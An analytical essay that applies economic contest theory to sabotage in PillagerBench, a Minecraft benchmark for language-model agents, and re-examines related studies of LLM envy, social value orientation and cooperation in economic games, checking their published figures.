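PillagerBench is ambiguous about whether agents should maximise the margin or just win, because Schipper and colleagues use the margin as the utility but tell agents in the rules to win. Their zero-sum model is compatible with either aim, because winning is also zero-sum if a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

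An agent that stopped harvesting to protect a two-point lead could be following its instructions correctly while scoring poorly on the stated utility. But it would have to know that it was ahead, and TactiCrafter may not know this. An agent that doesn't know the score can't tell whether to play safe or take risks.

### The economic model of a contest

Economists usually assume that competitors care about winning a prize and about what it costs them to try. In the model that Chowdhury and Gürtler set out, each competitor i chooses an amount of productive effort, e_i, and an amount of sabotage against each rival j, s_ij. The winner receives a prize worth w₁, and everyone else receives a smaller prize worth w₂. The difference, Δw = w₁ − w₂, is called the prize spread. Competitor i's expected payoff is

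π_i = w₂ + p_i(e, s) Δw − c_i(e_i, s_i)

Here p_i(e, s) is i's probability of winning, given everyone's effort e and sabotage s, and c_i is the cost of i's own effort and sabotage. When i increases either one, p_i rises or stays the same, and c_i rises.

If the best choice includes some of both activities, it has to satisfy two conditions:

(∂p_i / ∂e_i) Δw = ∂c_i / ∂e_i

(∂p_i / ∂s_ij) Δw = ∂c_i / ∂s_ij

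The left side of each equation is the benefit of a little more effort or sabotage, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. The right side is the extra cost. A competitor should do more of each activity until the two sides are equal. If the cost of even the first bit of sabotage exceeds its benefit, the competitor should not sabotage at all.

The Minecraft games are a special case because the only cost is time. A second of harvesting costs the same as a second of raiding, so the two conditions reduce to

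∂p_i / ∂e_i = ∂p_i / ∂s_ij

The last second spent on each activity should add the same amount to the chance of winning. If neither activity affects how much the margin varies, this gives the same plan as maximising the margin.

The prize spread no longer appears in the equation. A team has a fixed two minutes and cannot save any of that time for something else, so an agent that cared only about winning would divide its time the same way for a small prize as for a large one. Workers, by contrast, can respond to a bigger prize by giving up free time to work harder, sabotage more, or both.

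### Why bigger prizes can backfire

In Lazear's workplace setting, the prize spread is the difference in pay between the worker who gets promoted and the one who doesn't. A larger spread makes winning more valuable, which increases the left side of both conditions. Workers then put in more effort but also sabotage each other more.

Whether the firm benefits depends on whether effort or sabotage grows faster. For two identical workers, let x be the prize spread multiplied by the extra chance of winning from one more unit of effort or sabotage. Suppose effort costs e³/3 and sabotage costs 2s². The two conditions become e² = x and 4s = x, so each worker chooses e = √x and s = x/4. If each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of the other worker's output, each worker's output is √x − x/4.

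When the pay spread x is 1, each worker puts in 1 unit of effort and loses 0.25 to sabotage, for an output of 0.75. When x is 4, effort is 2 and sabotage is 1, so output rises to 1. When x is 9, effort is 3 but sabotage is 2.25, so output falls back to 0.75. When x is 16, sabotage destroys everything the workers produce. Output is highest when x is 4, so the firm should make pay more equal if the spread is above that level.

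If sabotage were difficult enough, or grew no faster than effort, a larger pay spread would keep increasing output. Lazear's argument therefore supports making pay somewhat more equal where workers can easily harm each other, even though they will also put in less effort.

Laboratory experiments support the prediction about sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite several in which participants sabotaged each other more when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes was larger. In other experiments, the people who set the prizes chose larger gaps when sabotage was impossible.

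Football offers a test outside the laboratory because leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three to encourage attacking play. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared how the same teams played in the league and in a competition where the rewards had not changed. In the league, the teams attacked more but also played much more destructively, and the number of goals did not change overall. Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe a study of Spanish football by del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010), *The effect of incentives on sabotage*, which found that after the change, winning teams became more likely to have a player sent off.

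Garicano and Palacios-Huerta count fouls and extra defenders as signs of sabotage. Many football fans would call adding defenders ordinary defending. It stops the other team from scoring, so it fits the idea of points denied better than the everyday meaning of sabotage.

### More than two teams

With two teams, anything that hurts the rival helps the saboteur. With three or more, sabotaging one rival also helps all the others, who put no effort into it. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning competitors have less reason to use it as their number grows.

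Suppose each team would normally score 10 points, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the points scored. Economists often use this rule to model contests in which luck plays a part. One team has time either to score 2 more points or to deny one rival 2 points.

| Number of teams | Chance of winning at first | After scoring 2 more points | After denying one rival 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
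| 2 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% |

With two teams, sabotage is slightly better than scoring for winning. With three, sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for scoring. The victim's chance falls by 4.8 percentage points, and half of that goes to the uninvolved team. With ten teams, sabotage has little benefit for the saboteur.

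The margin changes in a similar way if a team compares itself with the average of its rivals. With three teams, denying one rival a point lowers the rivals' average by only half a point, but scoring a point still improves the margin by a full point.

Konrad's argument depends on each act of sabotage having a single victim. If a character in a larger version of Dash and Dine destroyed a crop that every other team needed, it would hurt all of them. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention an experiment in which sabotage lowered every opponent's output, and the number of competitors did not affect how much sabotage took place.

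The number of serious rivals may matter more than the total number. If one competitor is certain to beat everyone else, the others can win only by beating that competitor. Chowdhury and Gürtler show that any saboteur should then target only the favourite. The contest therefore works much like one between two sides, however many competitors have entered.

Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, found a similar pattern on Threadless, a website where members submit designs to contests and rate one another's entries. They analysed 38 million ratings from 75,000 people over ten years. For comparison, they used ratings from members who had not entered a contest and so had nothing to gain from rating unfairly. Sabotage was common even with many entrants. Less skilled members tended to promote their own entries and did not sabotage others. As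 members became more skilled, they promoted themselves less and gave unfairly low ratings, mostly to their closest competitors, while they were lenient towards people who did not threaten their chances.

PillagerBench's software allows any number of teams, but both of its scenarios have two. When one team denies the other a point, no third team shares the benefit, so these games are unusually favourable to sabotage.

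## What PillagerBench measured

In PillagerBench's results, teams that denied their opponents many points won often or lost often depending on the scenario, the language model and the scaffold. The results varied this way even though each game had only two teams, a setup in which a well-chosen raid should help a team win.

Schipper and colleagues put the system they were testing on the red team and a scripted opponent on the blue team. Each of the three full runs had five consecutive games against each script, for a total of 75 games of Mushroom War and 75 of Dash and Dine. Points in Dash and Dine, the cooking game, were divided by ten. Otherwise they would have dominated the averages for points, points denied and margin. The division does not affect the win rate.

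A fifth of the games were against *do_nothing*, which scores almost nothing, so a system can reach a 20% win rate without beating any opponent that plays. The best system in the main comparison won 46% of its games. If it won every game against *do_nothing*, it won only about a third of the others.

### The scripted teams

Schipper and colleagues also had the scripts play each other, in 40 games of Mushroom War and 20 of Dash and Dine, presumably for each pairing. These games are easier to interpret than the language models' games because the scripts' tactics are known in advance.

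In Mushroom War, *passive*, which never sabotages, scored the most points. *Slimy*, which places slime in the rival's area, scored fewer points but won nearly as often. *Aggressive* and *balanced*, the two scripts that break the rival's mushrooms, denied their opponents many points but scored few themselves.

All four scripts farm the same way at home, so the raids probably account for much of the difference in scores. Schipper and colleagues attribute the raiders' low scores to the time sabotage takes and the fallen mushrooms the rival may pick up, but only the lost time can explain why the raiders' own scores were so low.

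Placing slime may be an easier form of sabotage. A character that clears slime at home picks up the blocks and can use them in a raid. A slime block also gives the rival no mushrooms, and the rival has to spend time removing it.

In Dash and Dine, the *berries* script led on points, points denied and win rate, losing only to *potato_cookie*. Sweet berries grow back quickly and are worth a reasonable number of points. The script's replanting also gives it more bushes to harvest, so sabotage reduces its own scoring much less than it reduces the scoring of a team that walks across the Mushroom War arena to break blocks it cannot use.

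*Potato_cookie* uses the same method in reverse, replacing berry bushes with potatoes. Against a rival that grew neither crop, this replanting might bring in extra food without denying the rival much.

Dash and Dine teams also took longer to score their first points than Mushroom War teams, especially if they made cake, beetroot soup or baked potatoes. Raids on such teams probably work best early. Once a team has picked all the potatoes it needs, destroying the remaining plants achieves little.

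### Three language models

Schipper and colleagues then compared three language models in the TactiCrafter scaffold. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and set o3-mini to medium reasoning effort. The last column of the table, the opponents' average score, is not in the paper and was calculated by subtracting the margin from the team's own points.

| Model | Points (P) | Points denied (S) | Margin (D) | Win rate (W) | Opponents' points (P − D) |
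|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.05 | 1.55 | −1.16 | 0.46 | 14.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.10 | 1.00 | −2.60 | 0.40 | 14.70 |
| o3-mini | 7.91 | 2.44 | −5.50 | 0.36 | 13.41 |

All three models lost more games than they won. GPT-4o had the best result on every measure except points denied, where o3-mini led. Gemini scored slightly less than GPT-4o and also denied its opponents fewer points.

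o3-mini scored 5.14 fewer points per game than GPT-4o and denied its opponents 0.89 more, a loss of almost six points for each additional point denied. It denied its opponents about 15% of what they scored when left alone. To match GPT-4o's margin without scoring more, it would have had to deny them more than 40%, or about 6.7 points per game.

The figures fit Schipper and colleagues' conclusion that o3-mini lowered its own score by focusing on sabotage, but slow responses or faulty code could also have lowered it. The paper does not report how many raids any of the models made.

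The averages also combine two very different games. Schipper and colleagues published results against each opponent for TactiCrafter with GPT-4o, but not with o3-mini. The o3-mini version may have denied opponents points mostly by raiding in Mushroom War or mostly by taking shared crops in Dash and Dine.

The tables contain no error bars, but the number of games gives some idea of how much luck could matter. Counting draws as half, GPT-4o won about 69 of its 150 games, Gemini 60 and o3-mini 54. If the games were independent, two equally good systems would typically differ by nearly 6 percentage points by chance. GPT-4o's lead of 10 percentage points over o3-mini is less than twice that, and its lead of 6 over Gemini could easily be luck. The games within a series are not fully independent, though, because the agents carry notes from one game to the next.

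Over the five games of a series, all three models reached their best margin early and then got much worse. GPT-4o and Gemini recovered enough to finish with a better margin than in the first game, and GPT-4o improved the most. o3-mini finished with a worse margin than it started with. If its problem was how it balanced scoring and sabotage, experience from earlier games did not lead it to a better balance.

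### Changing the scaffold

The same model can also shift between scoring and sabotage when the scaffold changes. Schipper and colleagues tested this with an ablation study, removing one part of TactiCrafter at a time while keeping GPT-4o as the model. They also tried GPT-4o with a much simpler scaffold, in which they prompted the model once before each game to reason step by step and write the code for both characters. A fourth system used no language model and performed random actions.

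| System | Points (P) | Points denied (S) | Margin (D) | Win rate (W) | Opponents' points (P − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full TactiCrafter | 13.05 | 1.55 | −1.16 | 0.46 | 14.21 |
| GPT-4o, no opponent model | 11.83 | 2.32 | −1.68 | 0.45 | 13.51 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 11.33 | 1.41 | −2.88 | 0.42 | 14.21 |
| Random actions | 1.33 | 0.67 | −13.66 | 0.15 | 14.99 |

Without the opponent model, the part of TactiCrafter that guesses the other team's tactics, GPT-4o scored 1.22 fewer points and denied its opponents 0.77 more points. The win rate fell by only one percentage point, which is one or two games out of 150.

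Removing the opponent model increased the points GPT-4o denied its opponents by almost as much as switching to o3-mini did. Opponents scored 13.51 points against GPT-4o without the opponent model and 13.41 against o3-mini, but GPT-4o itself still scored 11.83 points, compared with o3-mini's 7.91. A team could therefore hold its opponents to about 13.5 points while giving up far fewer of its own points than o3-mini did, so o3-mini differs mainly in its low score.

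Removing the causal model, which keeps the list of actions and the items they need and yield, had a smaller effect on GPT-4o's score. Without it, GPT-4o still scored 12.80 points, denied its opponents more points than the full system did, and had the best margin of the three TactiCrafter versions. The full system had a slightly higher win rate.

Schipper and colleagues suggest that the knowledge from these two modules may have made the agents more defensive, so that they concentrated on collecting points and protecting themselves against sabotage. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by counting raids or comparing the written tactics. Even without the opponent model, the agents could learn something about their rivals from the chat log in the record of the previous game, and they could have used it to choose targets for sabotage.

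The random team was not trying to sabotage its opponents, yet it denied them 0.67 points per game, compared with 1.00 for Gemini. Some of this may be chance, and some may come from random actions that happened to break or pick something the opponents needed. The random team lost nearly every game against opponents other than *do_nothing*.

### Checking the figures

Readers can check the published tables with the relation D = P + S − σ. Schipper and colleagues do not state the baseline σ for the full set of opponents, but σ = P + S − D should be the same for every system, because they all played the same opponents the same number of times.

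The value of σ is 15.76 for GPT-4o, 15.70 for Gemini and 15.85 for o3-mini. It is 15.83 for GPT-4o without the opponent model, 15.62 for the single-prompt version and 15.66 for the random team. These values differ by at most 0.23 points. Rounding can shift each one by no more than 0.015, so most of the variation must have another cause. Some games may have failed and dropped out of the averages, so that the mix of opponents differed slightly between systems.

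According to the published sabotage scores (S), the full TactiCrafter denied its opponents 1.55 points and the single-prompt version denied them 1.41, but opponents averaged 14.21 points against both. The 0.14-point difference comes entirely from σ, so it is not evidence that the full TactiCrafter was better at stopping its opponents from scoring.

The difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o is large enough to remain after this check. Opponents scored 0.80 fewer points against o3-mini than against GPT-4o, close to the published difference of 0.89 in points denied. They scored 0.70 fewer points when GPT-4o played without the opponent model, close to the published difference of 0.77.

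The check also helps with the version without the causal model, which scored 12.80 points and had a better margin than −1.16. With a σ of about 15.7, it must have denied its opponents more than about 1.7 points per game.

### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Sabotage should work better when a team knows what its opponent relies on. To test how well TactiCrafter adapts, Schipper and colleagues had it play five games against one script and then saved everything it had learned. From that saved state, it played a sixth game against each script in the scenario, including the one it had already played. They repeated this for every starting opponent and ran the whole experiment three times, which gave 15 test games against familiar opponents and 60 against unfamiliar ones in each scenario.

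| Scenario and opponent | Points (P) | Points denied (S) | Margin (D) | Win rate (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War, familiar | 15.53 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mushroom War, unfamiliar | 13.95 | −0.71 | −3.65 | 0.33 |
| Dash and Dine, familiar | 11.12 | 5.91 | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| Dash and Dine, unfamiliar | 10.32 | 1.94 | −2.04 | 0.44 |

In both scenarios, TactiCrafter scored more points and denied more points against familiar opponents than against unfamiliar ones. Its margin improved by 3.98 points in Mushroom War, with 2.40 coming from points denied, and by 4.77 points in Dash and Dine, with 3.97 coming from points denied. Most of the benefit of knowing the opponent therefore came from reducing the opponent's score.

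These figures also fit the formula, giving a σ of 16.89 for both Mushroom War rows and 14.30 for both Dash and Dine rows. Familiar Dash and Dine opponents averaged 8.39 points, about 41% less than they scored against *do_nothing*. TactiCrafter denied far more points here than o3-mini did in the main comparison and still won 60% of the games, so a high sabotage score is compatible with winning.

This result seems to conflict with the ablation study, in which GPT-4o denied more points without the opponent model. Accurate information may make each raid more effective but also lead the agents to spend more time farming. Another possibility is that wrong information is worse than none. After five games against *potato_cookie*, for example, TactiCrafter might waste time destroying potatoes that its next opponent never intended to use. Neither experiment measured the number of raids, so we can't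 choose between these explanations.

In Mushroom War, unfamiliar opponents scored 17.60 points on average, slightly more than the 16.89 they scored against a team that did nothing, so the sabotage score is negative. Raids may have raised the opponents' score by dropping mushrooms for them to collect, or the difference may be ordinary variation in the harvest.

With a familiar opponent, TactiCrafter had a slightly positive average margin in Mushroom War but won only a third of its games. The games against *do_nothing* probably explain much of this. If TactiCrafter scored its usual 15.53 points against *do_nothing*, which scored none, its average margin against the other four scripts would have been about −3.5. The large margin against *do_nothing* would then have made the overall average positive despite the losses to other scripts.

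The Mushroom War win rate was the same against unfamiliar opponents as against familiar ones, which Schipper and colleagues take as a sign that specialising in one opponent matters less there than in Dash and Dine. This evidence is weak because a win rate of 0.33 in 15 games is only five wins, three of which may have been against *do_nothing*. One more win would have raised the rate to 0.40. The margin fell by nearly as much in Mushroom War as in Dash and Dine when the opponent was unfamiliar, which is evidence against their interpretation.

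Some of what TactiCrafter learned carried over to other opponents. Schipper and colleagues report that its margin against an unfamiliar script was still better than in a first game with no experience.

### Self-play

The scripts never change how they play, so the results against them do not show how well sabotage works against a team that responds to it. In self-play, TactiCrafter faced a copy of itself, and both copies could change their tactics after each game. Schipper and colleagues ran 20 consecutive games in each scenario and repeated this three times. After every five games, they tested the red team in one game against each script.

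In Mushroom War, self-play improved the red team's margin against the scripts from −8 to −1.8 after 15 games. In Dash and Dine, the margin fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 games. Each test had only 15 games per scenario (five opponents in each of three repeats), so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

Schipper and colleagues explain the difference by how much a team's plan depends on its opponent. Every Mushroom War team has to clear slime and harvest mushrooms, so an agent that learns to do this faster will do better against any opponent. In Dash and Dine, an agent that learns to destroy the crops its copy relies on may gain nothing against a script that makes different food. If the copy relies on sweet berries, for instance, destroying berry bushes will do little harm to *melon_pumpkin*.

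In the Dash and Dine series that the paper describes in detail, the agents also learned things unrelated to sabotage. Neither team scored more than 10 points in any of the first three games, but afterwards the teams passed 10 points about 65% of the time. In the fifth game, both teams' plans included signals between teammates, and the characters wasted a lot of time waiting for the signals. By the seventeenth game, the characters had stopped waiting and were following their tactics correctly.

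The scores remained erratic, and teams quite often scored nothing in the later games. Either more effective sabotage or a single coding mistake that left a character with no food to hand in could explain this. The red team also had bad luck in the seventeenth game, when its carrots yielded little and Raze could not replant the wheat.

Schipper and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way to make self-play more useful: clear the opponent model before TactiCrafter plays a new team, but keep the causal model. The causal model's knowledge applies whoever the opponent is. In the examples they checked, it listed the right ingredients for every action and 94.5% of the right results.

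### Newer models

All of these results come from language models released in 2024 and early 2025, and there appear to be no published PillagerBench results for newer ones. Schipper and colleagues list none on the project's code page. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the task design of PillagerBench and other Minecraft benchmarks, but not how well models play them.

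The recent test closest to PillagerBench is *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played 900 games that combine building an economy with fighting. A side wins by destroying the other's command centres, so there are no separate scores for points earned and points denied.

Repeating the Minecraft experiment would be fairly simple because the code can already connect to many models through OpenRouter, the service that Schipper and colleagues used for Gemini and o3-mini.

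## Preferring a lead to a higher score

In PillagerBench, o3-mini scored far fewer points than GPT-4o but held its opponents to slightly lower scores. An agent that wants points or a lead should prefer GPT-4o's result, while one that mainly wants to keep its opponents' score down should prefer o3-mini's. One number, the weight an agent places on its rival's score, can describe all three preferences.

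### The weight k

Suppose an agent always chooses the option with the highest value of

U = own points − k × rival's points

The weight k is the most points the agent will give up to take one point from its rival. An agent with k = 0 is a score-maximiser and ignores the rival's score. With k = 1 it maximises its lead, which is the zero-sum utility that Schipper and colleagues use. As k becomes very large, the agent aims almost entirely to lower its rival's score. An agent with a negative k is benevolent, and at k = −1 it maximises the two sides' total score.

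An agent would prefer o3-mini's average result to GPT-4o's only if the agent's k were above about 6.4, which is the 5.14 points o3-mini gave up divided by the 0.80 points its opponents lost. o3-mini may have been unable to match GPT-4o's score, so this threshold is not an estimate of o3-mini's k.

The weight k also determines how long a team should raid. In the earlier example with six blocks of time, any k above 0 justifies one block of sabotage, a k above 2/3 justifies two, and a k above 4 justifies three. Further blocks deny the rival nothing, so a team should not give up any harvest for them, however much it cares about hurting its rival.

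### Social value orientation

Psychologists have long measured a similar quantity, social value orientation, which is a person's preference about how to divide something between themselves and someone else. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes four orientations. Altruistic people put the other person's interests first, prosocial people maximise the total (k = −1), individualistic people maximise their own share (k = 0), and competitive people maximise their lead over the other person (k = 1).

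Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a widely used test, the slider measure. In each of six questions, a person picks one of nine ways to allocate points, such as 85 for themselves and 15 for the other person. The result is an angle:

angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

People above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

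The test doesn't distinguish well between people who want a lead and people who want to harm the other person as much as possible. Someone with k = 1 would keep 90 points on average and give the other person 38.3, for an angle of −16.3°. Someone with k = 100 would make the same six choices, because no question lets them give up more of their own points to hurt the other person more. The test also doesn't clearly detect mild hostility, since someone with k = 0.3 would get −7.8° and count as individualistic.

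Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the slider questions to eight language models. None was competitive on average, but the answers depended on the wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a human participant would choose. Listing the nine options in reverse order also changed some models' results.

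Saponara and colleagues found no link between these results and how the models played a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. But when the prompt assigned a model an orientation, more prosocial orientations generally made it less likely to take the pot. The models could act on a weight stated in the prompt, but the test didn't reveal a stable weight of their own.

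### Working out k from one choice

An agent's choice among a few fixed options can show what range its k falls in. In *neuralFOMO*, Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) offered language models four options, each giving points to the model itself and to a peer model. One set of options follows.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | Utility | Best if k is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | 5 − 7k | below 1/6 |
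| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 − k | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 + 2k | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | −1 + 6k | above 3/4 |

The limits come from setting neighbouring utilities equal. A and B are equally good when 5 − 7k = 4 − k, so k = 1/6. Moving from A to B lowers the agent's score by one point and its peer's by six, so even a slight preference for a lead justifies it. Moving from C to D lowers the agent's score by three points and its peer's by four, which is worthwhile only if k is above 3/4.

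D puts the agent five points ahead, so it is the correct choice if only the lead counts. It is spiteful if only the agent's own points count, because the agent gives up six points compared with A and gains nothing from the peer's loss. An observer therefore has to know what the agent was supposed to achieve before calling the choice spiteful.

Option A gives both models their highest score, so it is the best choice for a score-maximiser and for an agent that wants its peer to do well. Choosing A therefore doesn't show whether an agent is indifferent to its peer or benevolent towards it.

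### The neuralFOMO experiment

Pungalia and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They tested eight models, all since superseded, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Each conversation had three turns. The model first chose an option, then learned that its peer was ahead or behind by a small or large amount, and finally learned which option the peer had supposedly picked. It could change its choice after each update.

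Each of the eight models faced each of the other seven, which made 56 pairings. Four kinds of news about the score and four possible peer moves gave 16 conversations per pairing, or 896 for each set of options. There were three sets, which the paper calls payoff matrices M1, M2 and M3. The table above shows M2. The other two follow, with the model's own points first.

| Option | M1 | Best in M1 if k is | M3 | Best in M3 if k is |
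|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 7) | below 1/5 | (5, 9) | below 1/8 |
| B | (4, 2) | between 1/5 and 1 | (4, 1) | between 1/8 and 1 |
| C | (1, −1) | exactly 1, tied with B and D | (1, −2) | between 1 and 2 |
| D | (−3, −5) | above 1 | (−3, −4) | above 2 |

Pungalia and colleagues summarise the choices with three scores, averaged over turns and conversations. T₁ is how many of its own points the model gave up, as a share of the most it could have given up. T₂ rises with the model's lead and reaches 1 at the largest available lead. T₃ is the reduction in the peer's points, as a share of the largest possible reduction. In M1, option B gives T₁ = 1/8, T₂ = 1 and T₃ = 5/12.

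T₁ rises as a model gives up more of its own points, although the paper calls it "self-first" and treats a high value as self-interest. A model that always takes the most points for itself gets a T₁ of 0. So when Pungalia and colleagues report that self-interest rose from M1 to M3, the models were giving up more of their own points.

### What the models chose

In M2 and M3, Llama 4 Maverick started with B, switched to C when it was behind, and ended with D. This fits a k that rises as the model falls behind. In M1, however, it started with C and switched to A when it was behind, which gave its peer seven points. No fixed k explains both patterns.

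A wish to be ahead also doesn't easily explain Llama's final choice in M3. Llama chose D, which left it one point ahead with −3 points, while B would have left it three points ahead with 4. Llama's stated reason was that "the other model loses more points than me", which is true of D but doesn't make D better than B. Llama may have been hostile enough to have a k above 2, or it may have compared the two numbers within D without properly comparing the options.

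Grok 3 mini chose A throughout M3, so its k was below 1/8 there. It dismissed the effect on its peer's score as irrelevant to its strategy.

Pungalia and colleagues describe Mistral Small 3.2 as cooperative on the grounds that it consistently chose B and gave fairness as the reason. Yet they call Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 "rigid competitors", though they report that both chose B every time in M1. Models that make the same choices must get the same scores, but Mistral's were lower, so it presumably chose A some of the time. According to the paper's abstract, Mistral focused on its own gains, which would also fit choosing A.

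Calling B cooperative is odd, because in M1 it gives the two models 6 points between them, compared with 12 for A. A model that chose B in all three matrices would have a k between 1/5 and 2/3, meaning that it cared most about its own points but would give up a few of them to get ahead.

In one conversation, a Qwen model switched from A to C after seeing its peer's move, which reduced its own points from 5 to 1 and its peer's from 7 to −1. Pungalia and colleagues call this spite. Qwen's stated aim was to "maintain a more balanced score", which makes sense if it added its peer's supposed move to the total. In M1, options B, C and D each put the player who picks them two points ahead, so if the peer had picked one of these, C would have levelled the totals. B would also have levelled them, and Qwen would have lost one point instead of four.

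### Envy when behind

Economists often model envy with a weight that changes when a player falls behind. In a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player with x points whose rival has y gets

U = x − α(y − x) when behind, and U = x − β(x − y) when ahead

Here α measures envy and β measures guilt about being ahead. Rearranging the formula gives k = α/(1 + α) for a player who is behind and k = −β/(1 − β) for one who is ahead. The same player can therefore want to lower the score of a rival who is ahead and raise the score of one who is behind. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, which correspond to a k of about 0.4 to 0.5 when behind and −0.25 to −0.43 when ahead.

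Pungalia and colleagues cite this model, so it is a fair test of whether envy explains their results. A language model with a typical human α should choose B in all three matrices when it is so far behind that no option would put it ahead. In M2, it would need an α above 2 to choose C and above 3 to choose D. No amount of envy could justify D in M3, because that requires a k above 2 and α/(1 + α) is always below 1.

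*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the same formula to early language models' behaviour in a game where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The models generally showed less envy and more guilt than people. Llama 2 13B had an extremely large envy weight (α) because it rejected every offer. A model that didn't understand the game could also reject every offer, so a large fitted weight is weak evidence of a strong preference.

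### Problems with the neuralFOMO design

The prompt may have encouraged competition. It described a study that scored language models out of 100 on speed, reasoning and other factors, and mentioned that the model's choice would affect another model's score. It didn't specify whether the goal was a high score or a higher score than the other model's. A model that interpreted the study as a ranking had a good reason to prefer a lead to a higher score.

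Pungalia and colleagues assigned each peer's move rather than using real players, so the model couldn't influence a peer's behaviour by building trust or discouraging future attacks. They also asked the model twice whether it would change its choice, which may have prompted some of the switches.

M2 doesn't match its description either. Pungalia and colleagues call it the "increasing gap" matrix and say that scoring more points also widens the lead, so both motives favour the same choice. But in the matrix in their appendix, the model's lead grows from −2 to 5 as its own points fall from 5 to −1, so the model must choose between points and a lead.

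Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T₂ fell from 1 in M1 to about 0.6 in M2, then returned to 1 in M3. Claude chose B throughout, and its score changed because B gives the largest available lead in M1 and M3 but not in M2. Pungalia and colleagues suggest instead that Claude cared less about its relative position in M2.

Models in the study also rated their own envy in imagined workplace scenes, but the prompt urged them to acknowledge negative emotions, so these ratings are weak evidence of what they would choose.

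### Fitting a payoff function

A researcher can also estimate k from a series of moves in a game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) does this, mainly with Google's Gemini Pro, using two games in which agents compete but can all gain from restraint.

In the first, agents bid for shares of a resource. Each pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the resource, worth 1, and keeps a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps a profit of 0.9.

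The second is a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and extra output lowers everyone's profit per unit. If two agents produce x₁ and x₂, agent 1's profit is x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). In the Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its output alone, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1.

Yao and colleagues assumed that agent i acts as if it were maximising

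V_i = π_i + θ_i × (other agents' profits) − (γ_i / 2) × (sum of squared differences in output)

Here π_i is the agent's own profit and θ_i is its weight on other agents' profits, so k = −θ_i. The last term, with weight γ_i, penalises the agent for producing a different amount from the others. For each round, Yao and colleagues worked out which weights would make the agent's actual output the best choice.

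Agent 1 began at the equilibrium output of 5, where θ is 0. In the second round it cut its output to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, which implies a θ of 0.4. Agent 2 then cut its own output, and by the fifth round both agents produced 3.75, with a θ of 1. Each agent's k moved from 0 to −1.

Agent 1's benevolence ended when Yao and colleagues made the rival increase its output to 5.625. Agent 1 raised its own output to 5, and its estimated θ dropped to 0. In a run without such a betrayal, θ still fell to 0.6 in the second-last round and to 0 in the last.

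The response to the betrayal has another possible explanation, because one equation cannot determine both θ and γ. Yao and colleagues chose θ = 0 and γ = 1, which treats the agent as indifferent to its rival's profit but inclined to match its output. With γ = 0, the same move gives θ = −1/9, or k = 1/9, which is mild hostility. Agent 1 would have earned the most by producing about 4.7. By producing 5, it reduced its own profit by about 0.1 and its rival's by about 1.8. This looks like the retaliation found in human money-burning experiments.

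The next round gives another reason to doubt the estimates. The rival cut its output to 2.5 and agent 1 returned to 3.75, which Yao and colleagues interpret as θ = 1 and γ = 0. Those values do not satisfy their equation, because with γ = 0, θ would have to be 2.

### Why the signs of k differ

In the second Cournot round, agent 1 gave up one unit of profit, falling from 25 to 24, and its rival gained five. In neuralFOMO's M1, a model that chose B over A also gave up one point, but its peer lost five.

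Part of the explanation is that the Cournot agents expected to meet again. Their instructions were to maximise their own total profit over all the rounds (k = 0). Restraint can serve that goal if it leads the rival to show restraint too. The fall to θ = 0 in the last round supports this reading, because an agent that valued its rival's profit as an end in itself would have kept cooperating. The neuralFOMO models had nothing to gain from being generous to a peer that couldn't respond.

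The prompts also encouraged different behaviour. In one of their prompts for the bidding game, Yao and colleagues explained that lower bids benefit everyone, told the agent to establish cooperation, and recommended punishing a rival that exploits it. When they told agents to maximise their profit for the current round only, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. In neuralFOMO, the models were scored against each other.

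The experiments also differed in what they could detect. A benevolent model in neuralFOMO would have chosen A, just like a score-maximiser, so the study could detect hostility but not benevolence. Yao and colleagues later summarised their estimates in a rule for how θ changes from round to round, but that rule can't produce a negative θ, so it would represent a hostile agent as indifferent.

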